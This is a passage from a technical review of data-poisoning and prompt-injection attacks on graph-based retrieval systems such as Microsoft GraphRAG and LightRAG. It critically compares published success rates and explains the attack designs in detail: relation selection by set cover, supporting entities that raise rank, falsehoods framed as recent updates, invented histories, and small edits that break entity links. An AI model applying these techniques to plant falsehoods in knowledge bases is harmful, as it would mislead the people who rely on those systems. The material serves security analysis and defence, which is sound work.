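Some of the resistance may also arise only when the model writes its answer. *RAG Safety* (2025) reports an attack that inserted false relations directly into existing knowledge graphs, bypassing the extraction step, where a model might have dropped them. The two systems tested retrieved the false relations for a large share of questions but used them in their answers less often. Those systems differ from GraphRAG in many ways, but the result shows that a model can receive a retrieved falsehood and still not adopt it in its answer.

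### A stricter measure, and global search

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *KEPo*, used passage poisoning as a baseline for their own attack. They counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4o judged that the response supported the attacker's chosen answer and contained nothing that conflicted with it. They also calculated a second rate from only those questions the system had answered correctly on clean text, so that errors it already made without the attack would not count as successes.

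Their Graph-Story questions are about lesser-known fiction from before the twentieth century, and their Graph-Medical questions are about cancer treatment guidelines. To save money, they ran nano-graphrag instead of the full Microsoft system. They also tested HippoRAG 2, which ranks the contents of its graph with a variant of PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. All figures are percentages.

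| System | Graph-Story | Graph-Medical | MuSiQue | Average | Average where the clean answer was correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional RAG | 82.9 | 72.2 | 84.2 | 79.8 | 78.3 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 57.7 | 20.8 | 58.2 | 45.6 | 42.6 |
| nano-graphrag, local search | 51.5 | 15.2 | 53.6 | 40.1 | 31.5 |
| LightRAG, local mode | 36.8 | 14.8 | 47.6 | 33.1 | 30.7 |
| LightRAG, global mode | 28.8 | 13.4 | 39.5 | 27.2 | 22.9 |
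| nano-graphrag, global search | 15.4 | 10.4 | 6.3 | 10.7 | 8.3 |

The last column is the best evidence that the resistance is not just an artifact of multi-hop questions. With earlier errors excluded, passage poisoning succeeded on 78 percent of questions against conventional RAG and on about 31 percent against either graph system in local mode. The two studies agree fairly well where they overlap. On MuSiQue questions, the success rate against nano-graphrag is 53.6 percent here and 60.2 percent in *GraphRAG under Fire*. The rate here should be lower because the measure is stricter.

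The kind of question affects the rate about as much as the system does. For LightRAG's local mode, the rate is 14.8 percent on Graph-Medical but 55.3 percent on HotpotQA and 58.7 percent on Natural Questions, two older benchmarks that Chen and colleagues consider simpler. One of their medical examples asks for the main methods of diagnosing and monitoring rectal cancer, and the correct answer lists half a dozen tests. To succeed on such a question, the planted text has to displace the whole list, whereas a question with a one-word answer requires only one substitution.

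Chen and colleagues say global search is harder to poison because it ranks communities by their overall relevance to the question, and a few planted sentences hardly affect a community made up mostly of true text. This reasoning depends on nano-graphrag selecting only the top-ranked communities. Microsoft's original global search makes no such selection, so the 10.7 percent figure may not apply to it.

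They attribute the failure of passage poisoning in general to the planted text forming small, disconnected communities that rank low. They measured how high planted text ranked only for their own attack, so this explanation is also conjecture. It is also somewhat at odds with merging by name, which should attach most such passages to existing entities.

Chen and colleagues also tried two other kinds of planted text, word substitution and instructions. Both did poorly against GraphRAG, according to a chart that compares them with passage poisoning. In word substitution, the attacker replaces words with related ones to try to confuse the model. Chen and colleagues attribute its failure to how well large models understand text, but their own example changes New York's location from the United States to North America, which is still true. A substitution like that adds no false claim to the graph,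 so its failure is little evidence of how GraphRAG treats false claims.

### When the planted text is an instruction

A planted instruction is text addressed to the model, such as a command to abandon its task and produce some other output. In conventional RAG, the answering model receives the retrieved passage word for word. In GraphRAG, the passage first goes to a model whose task is to extract entities rather than answer questions.

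Chen and colleagues argue that an instruction contains no meaningful entities or relations, so nothing from it enters the graph. Their chart is consistent with this, but it shows results for final answers, and they don't report checking what the extracting model wrote. Whether the argument holds depends on the instruction and on how the model responds to it.

If the instruction names no entities and the model ignores it, the chunk yields no records. Local search finds chunks through the entities extracted from them, so it cannot retrieve this one, and the attack fails, as Chen and colleagues expect.

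An instruction that names things could pass through the pipeline as an ordinary false statement. Given a command to credit the Corvin Works with Marlow Dam, a model looking for entities could extract the company, the dam and a relation between them. Instructions and passage poisoning are hard to separate in any case. Chen and colleagues illustrate passage poisoning with a passage that tells the system which answer to give to a certain question.

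The extracting model might also follow the planted instruction. Chen and colleagues give the example of a command to output nothing, which would leave the chunk without any records. The operator loses nothing if the attacker wrote the whole document, but if the attacker inserted the command into an existing document, the true statements in the same chunk would be missing from the graph. A different command could make the model write records with no basis in the text, and the software would store them like any others. Chen and colleagues don't report how often an extracting model follows such commands.

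Finally, an instruction can bypass the graph. Local search passes original chunks to the answering model, so an instruction placed next to ordinary, extractable sentences could reach the model intact. LightRAG's mix mode could retrieve the instruction even without those sentences.

*GraphRAG-LTM* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that shows this route deserves attention. Its graph pipeline starts from chunks that resemble the question and adds relations extracted from those chunks and their neighbors in the graph. With Llama 3-8B as the answering model and one of the paper's three retrievers, indirect prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads) lowered the answer score from 25.6 to 17.6 on MuSiQue, but only from 55.8 to 53.0 on HotpotQA.

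### Replications and newer models

Tang and colleagues also tried passage poisoning on the same pipeline. With Llama 3-8B, it lowered the score on MuSiQue by about 11 points, from roughly 25 without poisoning. The score fell by about 4 points on HotpotQA and by less than 1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, another set of multi-hop questions based on Wikipedia. On HotpotQA, they found that several earlier attacks damaged conventional RAG much more than they damaged the graph pipeline. This agrees in direction with Liang and colleagues' result, although the graph pipeline lacks most of the steps that distinguish Microsoft GraphRAG.

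The clearest conflict comes from *Hop-Decayed Influence* (Park, Le and Cooper, 2026), which reports success rates for passage poisoning on Microsoft GraphRAG of 80.7 percent on HotpotQA and 80.4 percent on 2WikiMultiHopQA, using 1,000 questions from each. Park, Le and Cooper counted only questions that the system had answered correctly before the attack, so earlier errors can't have inflated the figures. Both rates are well above the 57.6 to 68.4 percent that Liang and colleagues found with the same model, GPT-4o-mini.

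Different questions may explain part of this, as they do for LightRAG. The amount of planted text probably differed too. Park and colleagues calculate that each modification in the passage poisoning attack altered the answers to 1.25 to 1.36 questions, which is hard to reconcile with planting five passages for every question. Their measure also counts any correct answer that later turns wrong, including those that change only because the graph was rebuilt. A rebuild without planted text would show how many answers change this way. Park and colleagues didn't report a figure for conventional RAG, so their result doesn't refute the claim that GraphRAG is more resistant, but it does make the absolute rates in *GraphRAG under Fire* look less dependable. At the other extreme, passage poisoning worked on only 33 of 150 questions about building regulations in He's tests of LightRAG.

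A survey, *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), repeats the finding that passage poisoning is less effective against GraphRAG, but it adds no new test.

None of these studies reports passage poisoning on Microsoft GraphRAG with a model released in 2026. Park and colleagues still used GPT-4o-mini. Chen and colleagues tried several answering models, including Claude Sonnet 4 from 2025, but only with their own attack and on LightRAG. It is unclear whether a stronger model would make poisoning more or less effective. It would probably miss less text during extraction, including the planted text, which would weaken any protection that omissions provide. But it might also be better at detecting conflicting statements and reporting them to the user.

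## Tests with passages aimed at shared relations

Passage poisoning plants a separate wrong answer for each question. Liang and colleagues also designed GragPoison, an attack specifically for GraphRAG that plants a false version of a relation that several questions depend on. In their example, one person asks how to detect the Stuxnet malware and another asks how to mitigate it. Both answers depend on which attack technique Stuxnet uses, so if the graph contains the wrong technique, both people get wrong advice.

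### Choosing the relations

The attacker first has a language model reason through each target question and list the entities and relations an answer would need. The attacker has never seen the graph, so these are guesses, and a weaker model's guesses are less accurate. Liang and colleagues attribute the lower success rates they got when they planned the attack with a small Llama model instead of GPT-4o to such mistakes.

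The attacker then needs a small set of relations such that every question depends on at least one of them. This is the set cover problem. Nobody knows a fast way to always find the smallest set, so GragPoison uses a greedy method. It picks the relation that the most questions depend on, sets those questions aside, and repeats with the remaining questions until none are left.

Here is how that works on five invented questions about a larger version of the Marlow Dam collection:

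| Question | Relations it depends on |
|---|---|
| 1. Which company built the dam that supplies Ferris? | Dam supplies Ferris; Hale Company built dam |
| 2. On which river is the dam that supplies Ferris? | Dam supplies Ferris; dam stands on River Osk |
| 3. Where is the head office of the company that built Marlow Dam? | Hale Company built dam; Hale Company has its office in Norwick |
| 4. Who founded the company that built Marlow Dam? | Hale Company built dam; Edda Hale founded Hale Company |
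| 5. Which museum did the mayor of Ferris open? | Ana Ruiz is mayor of Ferris; Ana Ruiz opened Ferris Museum |

Questions 1, 3 and 4 depend on who built the dam, so the method picks that relation and sets those questions aside. The relation between the dam and Ferris started with two questions, but question 1 is already covered, so it now has one, the same as the other relations behind questions 2 and 5. The method then picks any one relation behind each of these two questions, so three false relations are enough to attack all five questions.

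That doesn't necessarily save much text. By default, GragPoison plants eight short pieces per relation, three that state the false relation and five that support it. Passage poisoning plants five per question. The example therefore takes 24 pieces with GragPoison and 25 with passage poisoning. If all pieces are equally long, GragPoison needs less text only when the attacker has more than 1.6 questions per chosen relation. Liang and colleagues report that, with GPT-4o, each relation affected an average of 3.4 questions on the Geographical set, 3.2 on Medical and 2.3 on Cyber-Security.

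### Replacing the true relation

For each chosen relation, the attacker's model creates a competing relation by replacing the entity at one end with another of the same kind, such as one attack technique with another. The rest of the planted text stays close to the presumed wording of the true statement so that it matches the same questions.

Liang and colleagues argue that the competing relation is not enough by itself, because the answering model may receive both versions and detect the contradiction. The planted text therefore presents the false relation as an update. It gives the false relation a later date than the true one, says the true one no longer holds, and gives a reason for the change. The date falls after the model's training data ends, which should make the model rely less on what it learned in training.

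A claim that a relation has changed fits malware, which can adopt a new technique, better than it fits the builder of a finished dam. To attack the relation between the dam and the Hale Company, the planted text would have to claim instead that later research had corrected the historical record.

Presenting the falsehood as an update to an earlier claim could also help it survive merging, in a description such as "once credited to the Hale Company, now known to be the work of the Corvin Works".

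### Supporting relations in the ranking example

In the earlier ranking example, the local search had room for four relations, and the false one about the Corvin Works ranked fifth. To raise the rank of such a relation, GragPoison invents supporting entities and links each one to both entities in the relation. One might be a quarry that supposedly sold stone to the Corvin Works for Marlow Dam. Each supporting entity adds one to the degrees of both CORVIN WORKS and MARLOW DAM.

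The table gives the sum of degrees for each relation, assuming that the search selects the same five entities as before.

| Relation | No supporting entities | Five | Seven | Nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARLOW DAM supplies FERRIS | 27 | 32 | 34 | 36 |
| FERRIS lies on RIVER OSK | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| MARLOW DAM stands on RIVER OSK | 22 | 27 | 29 | 31 |
| HALE COMPANY built MARLOW DAM (true) | 21 | 26 | 28 | 30 |
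| CORVIN WORKS built MARLOW DAM (false) | 13 | 23 | 27 | 31 |

With five supporting entities, GragPoison's default, the false relation is still in fifth place. With seven, it gets into the context but pushes out the relation between Ferris and the river. The true relation about the builder stays because it also includes the dam, so every new link to the dam raises its sum too. With nine, the false relation overtakes the true one, but both still reach the answering model. The story about a change matters because the model has to choose between them.

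The false relation overtakes the true one once the supporting entities at least equal the true entity's relations in number. The Hale Company has nine relations. In the graphs that Liang and colleagues tested, the average entity has between 0.4 and 1.5 relations, so five supporting entities would usually be more than enough. An attacker might need more in a denser graph.

Supporting entities can also change which entities the search selects. Their descriptions contain little besides the dam and the Corvin Works, so they may match the question closely. Suppose there are five supporting entities, and the search selects two of them along with FERRIS, MARLOW DAM and CORVIN WORKS. HALE COMPANY and RIVER OSK are no longer selected, so the true relation becomes external and ranks behind all the internal ones, which removes the true builder from the list. The four places go to the relation between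 the dam and Ferris (32), the false relation (23), and the links from the dam to the two supporting entities (19 each).

The same change affects community summaries if the search ranks communities by their number of selected entities. Suppose the dam, the river, the Corvin Works and the supporting entities form one community, and the Hale Company belongs to another with its other projects. Adding the supporting entities raises the number of selected entities in the dam's community from three to four and lowers the number in the Hale Company's community from one to zero, so the summary of the Hale Company's community drops in the ranking.

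This effect on summaries probably mattered little in the tests, because the settings left only 300 tokens for community summaries and few whole summaries would fit.

### Success rates

Liang and colleagues tested GragPoison on the four question sets they had used for passage poisoning. The table shows untargeted attack success rates in percent. GPT-4o wrote the planted text, and the systems ran on GPT-4o-mini.

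| Question set | Passage poisoning, Microsoft GraphRAG | GragPoison, Microsoft GraphRAG | GragPoison, LightRAG | GragPoison, nano-graphrag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 57.6 | 89.2 | 89.3 | 92.5 |
| Geographical | 59.3 | 76.1 | 76.8 | 79.9 |
| Medical | 58.9 | 75.8 | 78.6 | 83.3 |
| Cyber-Security | 68.4 | 96.4 | 94.7 | 98.4 |

GragPoison's success rate across the questions was 17 to 32 percentage points higher than that of passage poisoning. LightRAG was about as vulnerable as Microsoft GraphRAG even though it has no communities or community summaries, so the attack doesn't depend on them.

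A second measure is the share of questions for which the planted relation appeared in the answer's reasoning. With GPT-4o as the attacker's model, this share was 81.1 percent for Geographical questions, 82.3 percent for Medical and 96.4 percent for Cyber-Security. The Geographical and Medical figures are 5.0 and 6.5 percentage points higher than the shares of wrong answers. So for at least that share of questions in each set, the system repeated the falsehood but still gave an answer that counted as correct.

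One of the paper's medical examples suggests how this can happen. The question describes a patient's symptoms and asks for a suitable drug, and the planted text attributes one of the symptoms to a different disease. The attacked system discusses both diseases and lists drugs for each. The true relation is still present, but a reader would have trouble telling which half of the answer to trust.

In another example, about defending against a program that steals passwords, the answer mentions the true technique but says attackers have moved on from it. The answer cites an original chunk for three of its five recommendations and an entity record for the other two. Some of the false content may therefore have reached the answering model as ordinary retrieved text rather than through the graph.

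Questions that needed three relations were about as vulnerable as those that needed two. On 130 three-relation questions from MuSiQue, GragPoison succeeded 87.8 percent of the time. A wrong relation anywhere in the chain can lead the system to the wrong answer, and a longer chain gives the attacker more relations to choose from.

The size of the collection made little difference either. Liang and colleagues rebuilt the MuSiQue graph from a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of the documents, and the success rate fell from 92.5 to 89.2 percent. But the full graph has only 1,876 entities, less than a quarter as many as the podcast graph in the original GraphRAG experiments, so the test can't show how well the attack would work against a collection of millions of documents.

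### Which parts of the attack matter

Supporting relations made the biggest difference. Adding three raised the success rate by 40 to 60 percentage points, while increasing the number from five to ten added only about 1 point. At the default setting, the success rates in these experiments were between 81 and 98 percent. Without supporting relations, they must have been below 60 percent, no better than passage poisoning.

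Liang and colleagues attribute the gain to higher degrees and better community coverage. But their example of supporting text also repeats the competing relation, so adding five supporting pieces raises the number that state the falsehood from three to eight. Separating the two effects would require comparing five pieces that add new entities with five that only reword the falsehood.

Other results suggest that repetition helps only up to a point. Stating the competing relation in three different wordings instead of one helped substantially, but further variants helped little. Exact copies of the planted text had hardly any effect, which fits the way the software merges duplicates. But if the supporting relations were already in place and had brought the success rate near its maximum, these tests don't settle whether more repetition would help.

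The next table shows how many points the success rate fell when the attacker left out one element.

| Element left out | MuSiQue | Geographical | Medical | Cyber-Security | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that the false relation is more recent | 19.4 | 15.8 | 4.9 | 32.9 | 18.3 |
| Reason for the change | 5.6 | 6.4 | 10.7 | 23.5 | 11.6 |
| Denial that the true relation still holds | 7.5 | 8.5 | 10.7 | 1.1 | 7.0 |
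| Choice of a similar replacement entity | 6.9 | 7.4 | 3.9 | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| Spreading the planted pieces over different chunks | 3.2 | 2.2 | 7.8 | 3.5 | 4.2 |

The claim of recency matters most on average, but not on every set. On the Medical set, removing it lowered the result by only 4.9 points, less than half the drop from removing either the reason or the denial. Liang and colleagues don't explain why. They also attribute the 23.5-point drop to the Medical set in their text, but their table lists it under Cyber-Security.

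They say that spreading the pieces out helps because the extracting model reads each chunk only once and may miss some relations if several planted pieces are in the same chunk. Liang and colleagues also proposed such omissions as a reason for GraphRAG's resistance to passage poisoning. The average loss was 4.2 points, which suggests that the model didn't miss enough of the planted text to stop the attack.

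The smaller differences may be noise. With about 300 questions, a success rate near 90 percent has a standard error of about 1.7 points from sampling alone.

All these tests of individual elements also assume an attacker who knows the part of the graph behind each question. Liang and colleagues chose this setup so that wrong guesses wouldn't obscure the results. With GPT-4o, knowing the graph raised the success rate by 1.9 points on MuSiQue, 5.0 on Geographical, 7.7 on Medical and 1.8 on Cyber-Security. These gains are modest, so the elements may well rank similarly in importance for an attacker who has to guess, but the experiments don't confirm this. With the Llama model on Cyber-Security, the attacker's success rate was higher without the graph (96.9 percent) than with it (92.0 percent). Knowing the graph shouldn't hurt the attacker, so this is another sign that results can vary by a few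 points between runs.

### Problems with the comparison

GragPoison's lead over passage poisoning depends partly on the version of the paper. For passage poisoning on Cyber-Security, different versions give success rates of 93.4, 86.4 and 68.4 percent, all with GPT-4o as the attacker's model. GragPoison's rate is 96.4 percent in every version, so its lead is 3, 10 or 28 points.

The change also affects the claim that GraphRAG resists passage poisoning. The rate for conventional RAG on this set is 97.4 percent, so at 93.4 percent GraphRAG would have offered almost no protection. The figures for the Geographical and Medical sets differ by only 1 or 2 points between versions.

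The results for targeted attacks also raise doubts. In a targeted attack, GragPoison makes each question's chosen wrong answer one of the supporting entities, so that the path through the false relation leads to it. The success rates are 89.2 percent on MuSiQue, 74.5 percent on Geographical, 73.8 percent on Medical and 95.0 percent on Cyber-Security, at most 2 points below the rates for untargeted attacks. One would expect a larger gap, and for passage poisoning, as mentioned earlier, there is no gap.

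The paper's claim about saving text also needs correcting. The abstract says that GragPoison uses less than 68 percent of the text that passage poisoning needs, but the introduction says it uses 68 percent *less*. Both statements can be checked against the figures for planted tokens per question, with GPT-4o as the attacker's model.

| Question set | Passage poisoning | GragPoison, untargeted | Share of passage poisoning | GragPoison, targeted | Share of passage poisoning |
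|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 148.3 | 122.3 | 82% | 166.4 | 112% |
| Geographical | 154.2 | 104.7 | 68% | 174.3 | 113% |
| Medical | 164.8 | 133.0 | 81% | 153.6 | 93% |
| Cyber-Security | 138.4 | 116.5 | 84% | 131.6 | 95% |

The abstract's claim is correct only for the Geographical set, and the introduction's version isn't correct for any set. Even the largest saving with the Llama model, also on the Geographical set, is 58 percent. In targeted attacks, GragPoison uses more text than passage poisoning on two of the four sets, presumably because each question needs supporting text for its own wrong answer.

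The savings also depend on how much the questions overlap. Liang and colleagues built their MuSiQue questions using labels that mark which ones share a relation. Real users' questions may overlap less, which would shrink or reverse the savings.

The main result still matters, because an attack that succeeds on about nine questions in ten, as this one did on MuSiQue and Cyber-Security, would be serious whatever the baseline. But it was measured on small graphs, with questions that suit the attack. He also notes that each study of a graph attack has used its own test system and definition of success.

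### A falsehood as the latest development

Chen and colleagues built an attack called Knowledge Evolution Poison (KEPo) around the claim of recency. It targets individual questions instead of shared relations, but like GragPoison, it shapes the planted text to fit into the graph. The attacker must be able to query the system, because the first step is to ask the target question and record the answer.

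A language model takes the true facts and an associated date from that answer. It then writes a short history that starts with an invented earlier stage, moves to the true fact, and ends with the false answer, dated to the day of the attack. Short transitions connect the stages, and the text cites a source that sounds authoritative. For Marlow Dam, the history might start with early surveys of the River Osk, continue with the fact that historians long credited the Hale Company, and end with a claim that newly opened archives point to the Corvin Works.

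The planted text thus includes the true answer, presented as a belief that people used to hold. This gives the extracting model real entities to record, and merging then attaches the false content to well-established parts of the graph. The text also gives the answering model an explanation for any contradiction it finds.

Chen and colleagues justify the design with a measure called conditional perplexity, which indicates how surprising a text is to a language model that has just read another text. If *p* is the probability of the new text given the old one, and *n* is the number of tokens in the new text, then

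conditional perplexity = *p*^(−1/*n*).

Suppose a false statement has 20 tokens and, given the true facts, a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰. Its conditional perplexity is 10^(40/20), or 100. Now suppose a 20-token transition with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ comes before it. Chen and colleagues assume that the false statement follows almost inevitably from such a transition, so the two together still have a probability of about 10⁻²⁰. The combined text has 40 tokens, so its conditional perplexity is 10^(20/40), or about 3. They conclude that the false statement fits the existing knowledge better and will rank higher.

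The argument is weaker than it looks. Much of the improvement comes from averaging over a longer text. Even if the transition were as improbable as the falsehood, at 10⁻⁴⁰, perplexity would still drop from 100 to 10. The argument also assumes, unrealistically, that a model could predict the exact wording of the false statement almost with certainty. Most importantly, GraphRAG doesn't use perplexity when it merges entities, forms communities or ranks search results. A more direct explanation is that KEPo's text includes the right entities and marks one version as current for the answering model.

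### Linking several planted clusters

KEPo has a second form for attackers with several target questions. Each planted text produces a small cluster of entities in the graph, and the second form links these clusters, which is meant to create a large false community that ranks higher.

The attacker chooses which texts to link by comparing the embeddings of the false answers and picking the most similar pairs. Texts connected through these pairs form a group. The attacker extracts a small graph from each text in the group, finds the best-connected entity in each graph, and has a language model invent relations between those entities. For example, if one text credits the Corvin Works with the dam and another credits a Brandt Foundry with a bridge, a further sentence might say that the two firms were partners.

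Averaged over three question sets, the links raised the success rate by only 0.9 to 1.8 points, depending on the system. For global search on nano-graphrag, where a larger false community should have helped most, the gain was 1.4 points. Linking more than about five texts brought no further gain, and at eight the rate fell slightly. Chen and colleagues suggest that the texts become less related as their number grows.

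In GragPoison, by contrast, supporting relations added 40 to 60 points. One possible reason for the difference is that each KEPo text already connects its false statement to real entities, so further connections add less.

### KEPo's results by system and model

Chen and colleagues ran KEPo on the same systems and question sets as in their tests of passage poisoning, with the same strict measure of success. The table shows average percentages across the three sets. The last column includes only questions that the system had answered correctly before the attack.

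| System | Passage poisoning | GragPoison | KEPo | KEPo with links | KEPo with links, clean answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional RAG | 79.8 | 79.5 | 79.8 | 80.8 | 79.0 |
| nano-graphrag, local search | 40.1 | 53.8 | 72.2 | 73.1 | 63.5 |
| LightRAG, local mode | 33.1 | 49.1 | 65.3 | 67.0 | 62.3 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 45.6 | 46.9 | 61.7 | 62.8 | 60.3 |
| LightRAG, global mode | 27.2 | 36.9 | 50.3 | 52.1 | 44.7 |
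| nano-graphrag, global search | 10.7 | 10.7 | 31.7 | 33.1 | 27.8 |

All the attacks do about equally well against conventional RAG. On the graph systems, KEPo succeeds roughly twice as often as passage poisoning in LightRAG's two modes and three times as often in global search on nano-graphrag. KEPo also removes most of the protection that these systems offered against passage poisoning in local search.

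Global search remains the hardest target, and success rates vary widely between question sets. Without links, KEPo succeeded there on 41.6 percent of the questions about lesser-known fiction, 43.3 percent of those about cancer guidelines, and only 10.3 percent of MuSiQue questions. In local search on the same system, MuSiQue was the easiest set to attack, with a success rate of 83.2 percent.

The comparison with GragPoison is unfair. Chen and colleagues re-implemented it from its paper and gave it one planted text per target, although the original design uses eight pieces per relation. They gave passage poisoning its usual five texts. Because much of GragPoison's effectiveness comes from supporting text, this setup probably weakened it.

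Even so, the results confirm part of what Liang and colleagues found. For local search on nano-graphrag with MuSiQue questions, GragPoison succeeded 80.2 percent of the time, compared with 53.6 percent for passage poisoning. The original study reported 92.5 and 60.2 percent. On the fiction questions, the two attacks performed almost equally, at 52.4 and 51.5 percent. GragPoison therefore seems to work best on questions that follow a short chain of facts, the kind Liang and colleagues designed it for.

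However, an attack can evidently do fairly well against a graph system without being designed for one. CorruptRAG, a refinement of passage poisoning for conventional RAG, matched or beat GragPoison's average on every graph system in these tests, also with one text per target. In LightRAG's local mode, it reached 57.8 percent, against 49.1 for GragPoison.

Chen and colleagues also tested KEPo with parts of its invented history removed, using LightRAG and the fiction questions. In local mode, the full attack succeeded on 63.3 percent of questions. The rate fell to 45.4 percent without the path from the earlier stage to the true fact, 46.5 percent without the path from the true fact to the false one, and 36.6 percent without either. Passage poisoning succeeded on 36.8 percent, so the invented history appears to account for all of KEPo's advantage over it in that setting.

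The path to the true fact matters as much as the path to the false one, which is odd because it doesn't contain the false answer. Length may partly explain this, since removing a path also shortens the text by 20 to 30 words. In a separate test, texts under 60 words did poorly, and the success rate rose with length up to about 100 to 120 words. A fair test would replace the missing path with neutral text of the same length.

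In LightRAG's search results for the cancer questions, the planted text ranked first only about 5 percent of the time, but it was in the top ten for 69.1 percent of questions in local mode and 78.2 percent in global mode. The attack succeeded on 57.4 percent of these questions in local mode and 42.5 percent in global mode. The answering model often received the falsehood but did not give it as its answer, especially in global mode.

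The choice of model affected success rates less than the choice of system. When weaker models wrote the planted text, the success rate fell by less than 5 points in LightRAG's local mode and by up to 9 in its global mode. As the answering model, Claude Sonnet 4 was no more resistant than the far smaller Llama 3.1-8B. In local mode, KEPo succeeded on 62.9 percent of fiction questions with Claude and 64.0 percent with Llama. On MuSiQue questions, it succeeded on 76.1 percent with Claude and 74.9 percent with Llama.

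## Tests that edit existing text or write to a graph memory

GragPoison, the attack by Liang and colleagues, leaves the true statement in the collection and adds a false one beside it. An attacker who can edit documents can replace the true statement instead. Suppose someone changes "the Hale Company" to "the Corvin Works" in the first sentence about Marlow Dam. If no other document names the builder, the true relation never enters the graph. The descriptions of the dam then don't contradict each other when the model merges them, and the false relation isn't ranked against a true one. The stored chunk identifiers also lead back to a document that the operator already trusts.

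An attacker could edit existing text wherever many people maintain it. In *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025) consider small changes to Wikipedia pages. They tested one attack that changes the answers to chosen questions and another that lowers accuracy on questions in general.

### Rewriting a few chunks to change an answer

The targeted attack starts from a question. A language model picks an entity from it, the target entity, and the attacker looks for the community in which a small edit should have the largest effect. Each community that contains the target entity gets a score:

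vulnerability score = (1 + *D*)(1 + *C*) ÷ log(1 + *T*).

*D* is the number of relations the entity has inside the community. *C* is its betweenness centrality, which measures how often the entity lies on the shortest path between two other members. *T* is the length of the community summary.

Communities in Microsoft GraphRAG are nested, so the attacker chooses between a narrow community and the broader ones that contain it. The table gives scores for two invented communities that contain MARLOW DAM. Centrality is a share between 0 and 1, length is in words, and logarithms are natural.

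| Community | *D* | *C* | *T* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: the dam and its builders | 5 | 0.6 | 200 | 6 × 1.6 ÷ 5.30 = 1.81 |
| Broad: the whole Osk valley | 11 | 0.2 | 800 | 12 × 1.2 ÷ 6.69 = 2.15 |

The broad community scores higher, although Wen and colleagues consider small communities more vulnerable. Summary length has little influence on the score because a logarithm grows slowly. A 200-word summary would have to grow to about 40,000 words to cancel a doubling of the numerator. An entity also has at least as many relations in a broad community as in a narrow one inside it, so the score may often favor the broad one.

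The attacker then collects the source chunks for the target entity, its direct neighbors and the relations among them, and ranks them. Half of a chunk's score depends on how central its entity is in this neighborhood, 30 percent on the chunk's similarity to the question, and 20 percent on its emotional tone. GPT-4o then rewrites the top chunks, changing facts or tone but keeping the style.

The study assumes the attacker can't see the graph, but the attacker uses degree, centrality, summary length and links to chunks, which all come from it. The paper doesn't explain where the attacker gets these values. Someone with a copy of the text could build a substitute graph with the same software, but it would differ somewhat from the operator's.

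Wen and colleagues tested the attack on Microsoft GraphRAG, with GPT-4o-mini building the graph. The three test texts were *The Little Prince* and the Wikipedia pages on the financial crisis of 2007–2008 and the Japanese asset price bubble. For each text, GPT-4o wrote 20 to 30 questions that require information from several sections, and people checked the questions. The table gives the attack's success rates in percent, alongside those for passage poisoning and for inserting emotional words such as "excellent".

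| Text | Targeted edits | Passage poisoning | Emotional words | Words changed by targeted edits, fewest | Words changed by targeted edits, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Little Prince* | 93.1 | 71.5 | 18.2 | 48 | 155 |
| Financial crisis | 89.5 | 68.9 | 14.3 | 76 | 325 |
| Japanese bubble | 91.2 | 70.8 | 15.8 | 113 | 334 |

The paper's summary of its findings pairs the 93.1 percent with 48 changed words out of 94,496. But 48 is the fewest words changed in *The Little Prince*, and the average is more than three times as high.

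The lead over passage poisoning is about 20 points, or four to six questions per text. It appears in all three texts, so it is probably not just chance. With 20 to 30 questions, though, no single run could produce 89.5 or 91.2 percent. These figures may be averages over several runs, but the paper doesn't mention repeated runs or how much the results varied.

The definition of success is also vague. A language model classified answers as "poisoned" or not, and GPT-4o, which had rewritten the text, also checked the outcomes. Inserting emotional words succeeded about 16 percent of the time, even though it asserts no particular false fact. Some successes, including some from the targeted attack, may therefore be changes of tone rather than false statements.

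Rewriting more chunks raised the attack's success rate from 55.8 percent with one chunk to 81.3 percent with two and 91.2 percent with three, but further chunks added little. This may be because a text often mentions an important fact in several places. If the attacker rewrites only one mention, the model still extracts the true version from the others, and both versions end up in the merged description. Rewriting every mention leaves only the false version to extract. Testing this explanation would require knowing how many true mentions remained after each edit, which Wen and colleagues don't report.

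The ranking of chunks seems to matter as well. Success fell to 65.3 percent when the attacker ranked them by centrality alone, to 58.2 percent by similarity alone and to 51.7 percent by tone alone. The exact weights given to these three measures hardly matter, because equal weights gave 89.8 percent, which is below the best result by less than one question per text.

### Breaking the links between mentions

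The second attack tries to make the extracting model lose track of which words refer to the same thing, rather than targeting a particular question. Suppose a document reads "Marlow Dam stands on the River Osk. It supplies the town of Ferris." If an editor replaces "It" with "The scheme", most readers will still understand the sentence, but the model may record THE SCHEME as a new entity. The dam then loses its relation with Ferris.

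Microsoft GraphRAG merges entities by name, so Wen and colleagues are not quite right that it depends on pronouns and similar references to recognize an entity across chunks. A vague pronoun would cause errors earlier, when the extracting model has to decide which name the pronoun stands for. The attack also varies the names themselves, which interferes with merging directly.

For each chunk, a language model proposes several rewrites, and the attacker keeps the one with the highest score:

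impact = 0.25 × *E* + 0.25 × *R* + 0.5 × (1 − *S*).

*E* and *R* measure how much the extracted entities and relations differ before and after the edit, and *S* is the similarity in meaning between the two versions of the chunk. According to the paper, the score favors rewrites that stay close to the original meaning, but the printed formula favors those that change it more. If two rewrites change the entities and relations equally, and their similarities to the original are 0.98 and 0.80, the last term adds 0.01 for the first and 0.10 for the second, so the attacker picks the second. This could be a misprint, but if the software used the same formula, some of the lost accuracy may come from statements that the edits made false.

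The attack lowered accuracy from 95 to 50 percent on Microsoft GraphRAG and from 90 to 45 percent on LightRAG. For comparison, Wen and colleagues replaced words with synonyms without regard to references, and accuracy fell only to 85 percent on both systems. In the attack, Wen and colleagues changed 60 words in the Wikipedia page on the Russo-Ukrainian War, which they count as 134,072 words long, and 32 words in *The Little Prince*. The paper doesn't report accuracy separately for each text.

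All these accuracy figures are multiples of 5 percent, as they would be if the test used 20 questions. In that case, the number of correct answers on Microsoft GraphRAG fell from 19 to 10. A drop that large is very unlikely to be chance, even with so few questions. The synonyms made a difference of only one or two questions, which could easily be chance.

The paper also compares the graphs before and after the attack.

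| System and text | Entities before | Entities after | Original entities kept | Relations before | Relations after | Original relations kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
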